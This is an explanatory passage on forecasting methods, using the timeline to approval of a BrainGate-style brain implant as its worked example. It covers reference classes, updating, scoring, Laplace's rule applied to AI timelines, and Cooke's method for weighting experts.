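Some of what the forecaster knew in early 2005 suggested a longer wait than the reference class did. Cyberkinetics had already fallen behind its plans for the pilot trial and was short of money. The task was also harder than it had been for most earlier implants. Loeb points out that most successful neural implants use technology little changed from 1970s heart pacemakers, while newer ones need many more channels packed closely together. Developers of most of the successful implants had also proved the basic principle before modern rules on design and testing applied. Loeb and Richmond (2021), in *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products*, add that complex, invasive treatments for small and varied groups of patients depend heavily on plans for approval and insurance payment, which academic researchers tend to neglect.

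If the forecaster thinks such evidence is twice as likely when a programme will miss its deadline as when it will meet it, the odds should halve. That takes 2010 from 4% to 2% and 2015 from 21% to 12%. The factor of two is a guess, but writing it down lets somebody else dispute it. The case for reducing the 2026 estimate is weaker, because one company's lack of cash in 2005 is weak evidence about companies founded ten years later. The harder task lowers that estimate and the later entrants raise it, so 40% seems about right. The remaining 60% covers every later year and "never".

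### Updating when nothing happens

Each year without an approval is evidence too. Imagine 100 programmes like BrainGate, of which 30 will eventually succeed. After 11 years, 11 or 12 of the 30 have their approval. That leaves about 18.5 future successes among the 88.5 programmes still waiting, or 21%. In general, the chance of eventual success falls from s to:

s(1 − F) / (1 − sF)

The probability falls only from 30% to 29% by the end of 2010, because approval within six years was always unlikely, and then to 7% by the end of 2025. A forecaster who had been 90% confident of success by 2010 would have to change their mind much sooner. Confident forecasts are useful in this respect if the people who make them are willing to revise them.

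The formula uses only elapsed time. A forecaster following the field would also know, for example, that Cyberkinetics had failed while university researchers carried on. The Economist counted 13 people who had received BrainGate between 2004 and early 2018. Freehand had been implanted in 61 patients by the time it was approved, and the vagus nerve stimulator in 454. At BrainGate's pace, reaching 61 would take until about 2070. This slow pace is stronger evidence against the programme than fourteen years without approval, but it does not apply to a new competitor with more money.

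### Changing the assumptions

The estimate uses four durations and a rough s. The table changes one assumption at a time, for a single programme, to show which ones matter.

| Assumption | By 2010 | By 2015 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | 11% | 26% |
| s is 15% | 1% | 6% | 13% |
| s is 45% | 3% | 17% | 39% |
| Cochlear implants counted from 1961 | 1% | 12% | 27% |
| Deep brain stimulation counted from 1962 | 2% | 7% | 19% |
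| Brain implants counted from 1998 | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| Wider curve, allowing for having only four cases | 4% | 12% | 24% |

The 1998 row starts from the first invasive BCI in a person, which *Summary of over Fifty Years with Brain-Computer Interfaces* credits to Philip Kennedy, and already allows for the seven years that had passed without an approval. Even so, the highest figure for 2010 is 10%. Someone could reject most of the choices made here and still have no reason to expect a product by then. The estimate for 2026 is much less secure because it depends mostly on s and the number of programmes, the two inputs with the least evidence.

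### Scoring the result

China approved NEO in March 2026, so the answers for the three deadlines are no, no and yes. The confident forecaster in the table gives 90% for 2010, and slightly more for the later dates because an approval by 2010 would also count for them.

| Forecast | By 2010 | By 2015 | By 2026 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "by 2010" | 90% | 95% | 99% | 0.57 |
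| 50% every time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| One programme | 2% | 11% | 26% | 0.19 |
| Midpoint, before adjustment | 4% | 21% | 42% | 0.13 |
| Midpoint, after adjustment | 2% | 12% | 40% | 0.12 |
| Three independent programmes | 6% | 31% | 59% | 0.09 |

The reference class scored much better than the confident forecast, and the specific evidence hardly improved the score. The order among the last three rows means very little, because all three deadlines concern one event. If China's regulator had taken ten months longer, the answer for the last deadline would have been no. The adjusted forecast would then have scored 0.06 and the three independent programmes 0.15. A criterion limited to American approval would have had the same effect, and a forecaster might easily have written one, since every duration in the reference class is American.

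Hindsight is a bigger problem than noise. Anyone who builds this estimate now knows the answer, and that can influence many of the choices. The study by Marcus and colleagues did not exist in 2005, and 2026 is an odd deadline to choose without knowing that something happened that year. The choice of reference class leaves the most room for bias. Using only cochlear implants, on the argument that they are the most ambitious of the four, gives a date of 2031. Using only the three approvals of 1997 gives 2014. Both choices sound sensible, but knowing the outcome will make one seem better.

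The cut-off at 2005 helps because it excludes devices such as NeuroPace's epilepsy implant, whose long development would push the estimate towards the truth. But it also makes the durations too short on average, because a programme that began human tests in 1990 and needed 25 years could not be in the class. For a live question, the best protection is to write down the rule for choosing cases before looking up any durations, and to publish the results for two or three alternative classes.

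### When there is no class

Human-level AI has no close precedent, so there are no durations to fit. A forecaster who knows only that people have been trying for a certain time can fall back on Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and starts by regarding every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2), as though there had been one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the count began. The chance of failing m more times in a row is:

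(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1)

Almost everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success within m years is therefore:

m / (n + m + 1)

AI became a field at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. For a forecaster in 2000, n is 44, and the chance of success by 2026 is 26/71, or 37%.

That number depends on a subjective choice of start date. Counting from 1800, on the view that people could have begun building such machines with the industrial revolution, cuts it to 11%. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, used the same method to estimate the chance, as of 2020, that by 2036 programs would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. Counting from 1956 gave 20%, but other start dates gave between 7% and 43%.

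The unit of trial matters as well. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy by treating time as continuous. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is:

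1 / (1 + t/T)

For AI in 2000 this again gives a 37% chance of success by 2026, because over 44 years the size of the slices makes little difference. The formula doesn't determine whether years are the right thing to count. Davidson also tried counting individual researchers' work and the computing power used, and the answers for 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%. The 71% came from counting each researcher's year of work as a trial. The number of researchers was growing fast, so a large share of all the trials would fall between 2020 and 2036.

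Davidson's main objection to the rule is that it starts too high. It implies that the founders of AI had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those odds are implausible for an ambitious research project, and they make the estimates for later dates too optimistic as well. Davidson instead chooses a lower chance for the first year, using rough comparisons with other ambitious technologies. If that chance is 1/N, the formula becomes m/(N + n + m − 1). With Davidson's central value of 1 in 300, the 37% for 2026 falls to 7%. With 1 in 100 it is 15%, and with 1 in 1,000 it is 2%.

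So the answer depends mostly on a number that somebody has to make up. Davidson admits this and favours a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Averaging over several versions of the model gives about 8% by 2036, with 1% to 18% also plausible. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, called the approach useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability anyone could judge. Davidson argues that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of probabilities over total effort, and that the result depends on the inputs. When Davidson modelled AI as a sequence of steps, the yearly chances came within a factor of two of the original model's after a few decades, which answers doubts about the mathematics better than doubts about the made-up number.

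Laplace's rule has two other faults. It gives every event a 100% chance of happening eventually, so forecasters have to add the possibility of "never" separately. Davidson's central version gives that possibility a 10% chance at the start. The rule also doesn't account for partial progress, so 2026 would count as one more failure despite that year's mathematical proofs.

Laplace's rule is least reliable when the history is short. Applied to brain implants in 2005 and counted from Kennedy's 1998 patient, it gives a 38% chance of approval by 2010, about four times the highest figure from the reference class. Sevilla and Erdil warn about cases like this, where people have been trying for only a few years and there is good reason to expect a long wait. An estimate based on the four precedents is better, even though they are imperfect.

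### Weighting experts by a test

Much of this example rests on judgement, especially the values of s and k. A forecaster could ask several specialists for these values and average the answers, but some specialists may be better than others at stating uncertainty. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for testing them first, usually called the classical model.

Each expert answers calibration questions from their own field. The organisers already know the answers or will soon learn them. In 2005, one question might have been "Of the 61 patients in the Freehand study, what percentage needed further surgery?" The answer was 20%. The expert gives three figures: one with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle estimate, and one with a 95% chance of being too high. The outer two figures form a 90% range.

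Each expert then receives two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for informativeness. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains that statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability of results at least this far from the expected pattern if the expert's probabilities were right. If five of ten true values fell outside an expert's ranges, the expert would score close to zero, because a well-calibrated person does that badly only about once in 600 tests. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor accuracy get no weight.

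Suppose one specialist gives BrainGate a 10% chance of approval by 2015 and another gives it 60%. The equally weighted average is 35%. If the first specialist gets four times the weight because of their test results, the average is 20%.

The test seems necessary. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts. It set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Weighted panels scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. Their statistical accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54, but their narrower ranges made up for it.

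Much of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges instead of single best guesses, even without weighting the experts differently. Many organisers ask for best guesses and average them. Cooke and colleagues found that this typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median, and 1.65 times as large as those from the weighted version. Moving from equal weights to the weighted version therefore reduced the typical error by only about an eighth. Organisers who can't prepare a set of calibration questions can still ask for ranges.

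Forecasters should take care when combining experts' ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the experts' probabilities instead keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

Critics have asked whether performance on a dozen questions reflects lasting skill or luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among each panel's members. If experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. They did not, and a difference that large would occur by chance at most about one time in a million. This is good evidence that some experts are better than others at these questions, although it comes from the method's inventor.

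The testing has limits that more data of the same kind won't remove. With ten calibration questions, an 80/20 split leaves only two for checking the weights. The advantage also depends on having at least one very good expert, and it shrinks when nobody on the panel does well on the test. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, acknowledge that researchers check the calibration questions because they can rarely check the forecasts a study was meant to produce. When the forecast is a technology date, it differs greatly from the calibration questions. An expert who can estimate how many Freehand patients needed more surgery has shown that they can judge how much they know about existing implants. Estimating when a regulator will approve a device that nobody has yet designed may require a different kind of knowledge, and no set of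 calibration questions in 2005 could have tested it.
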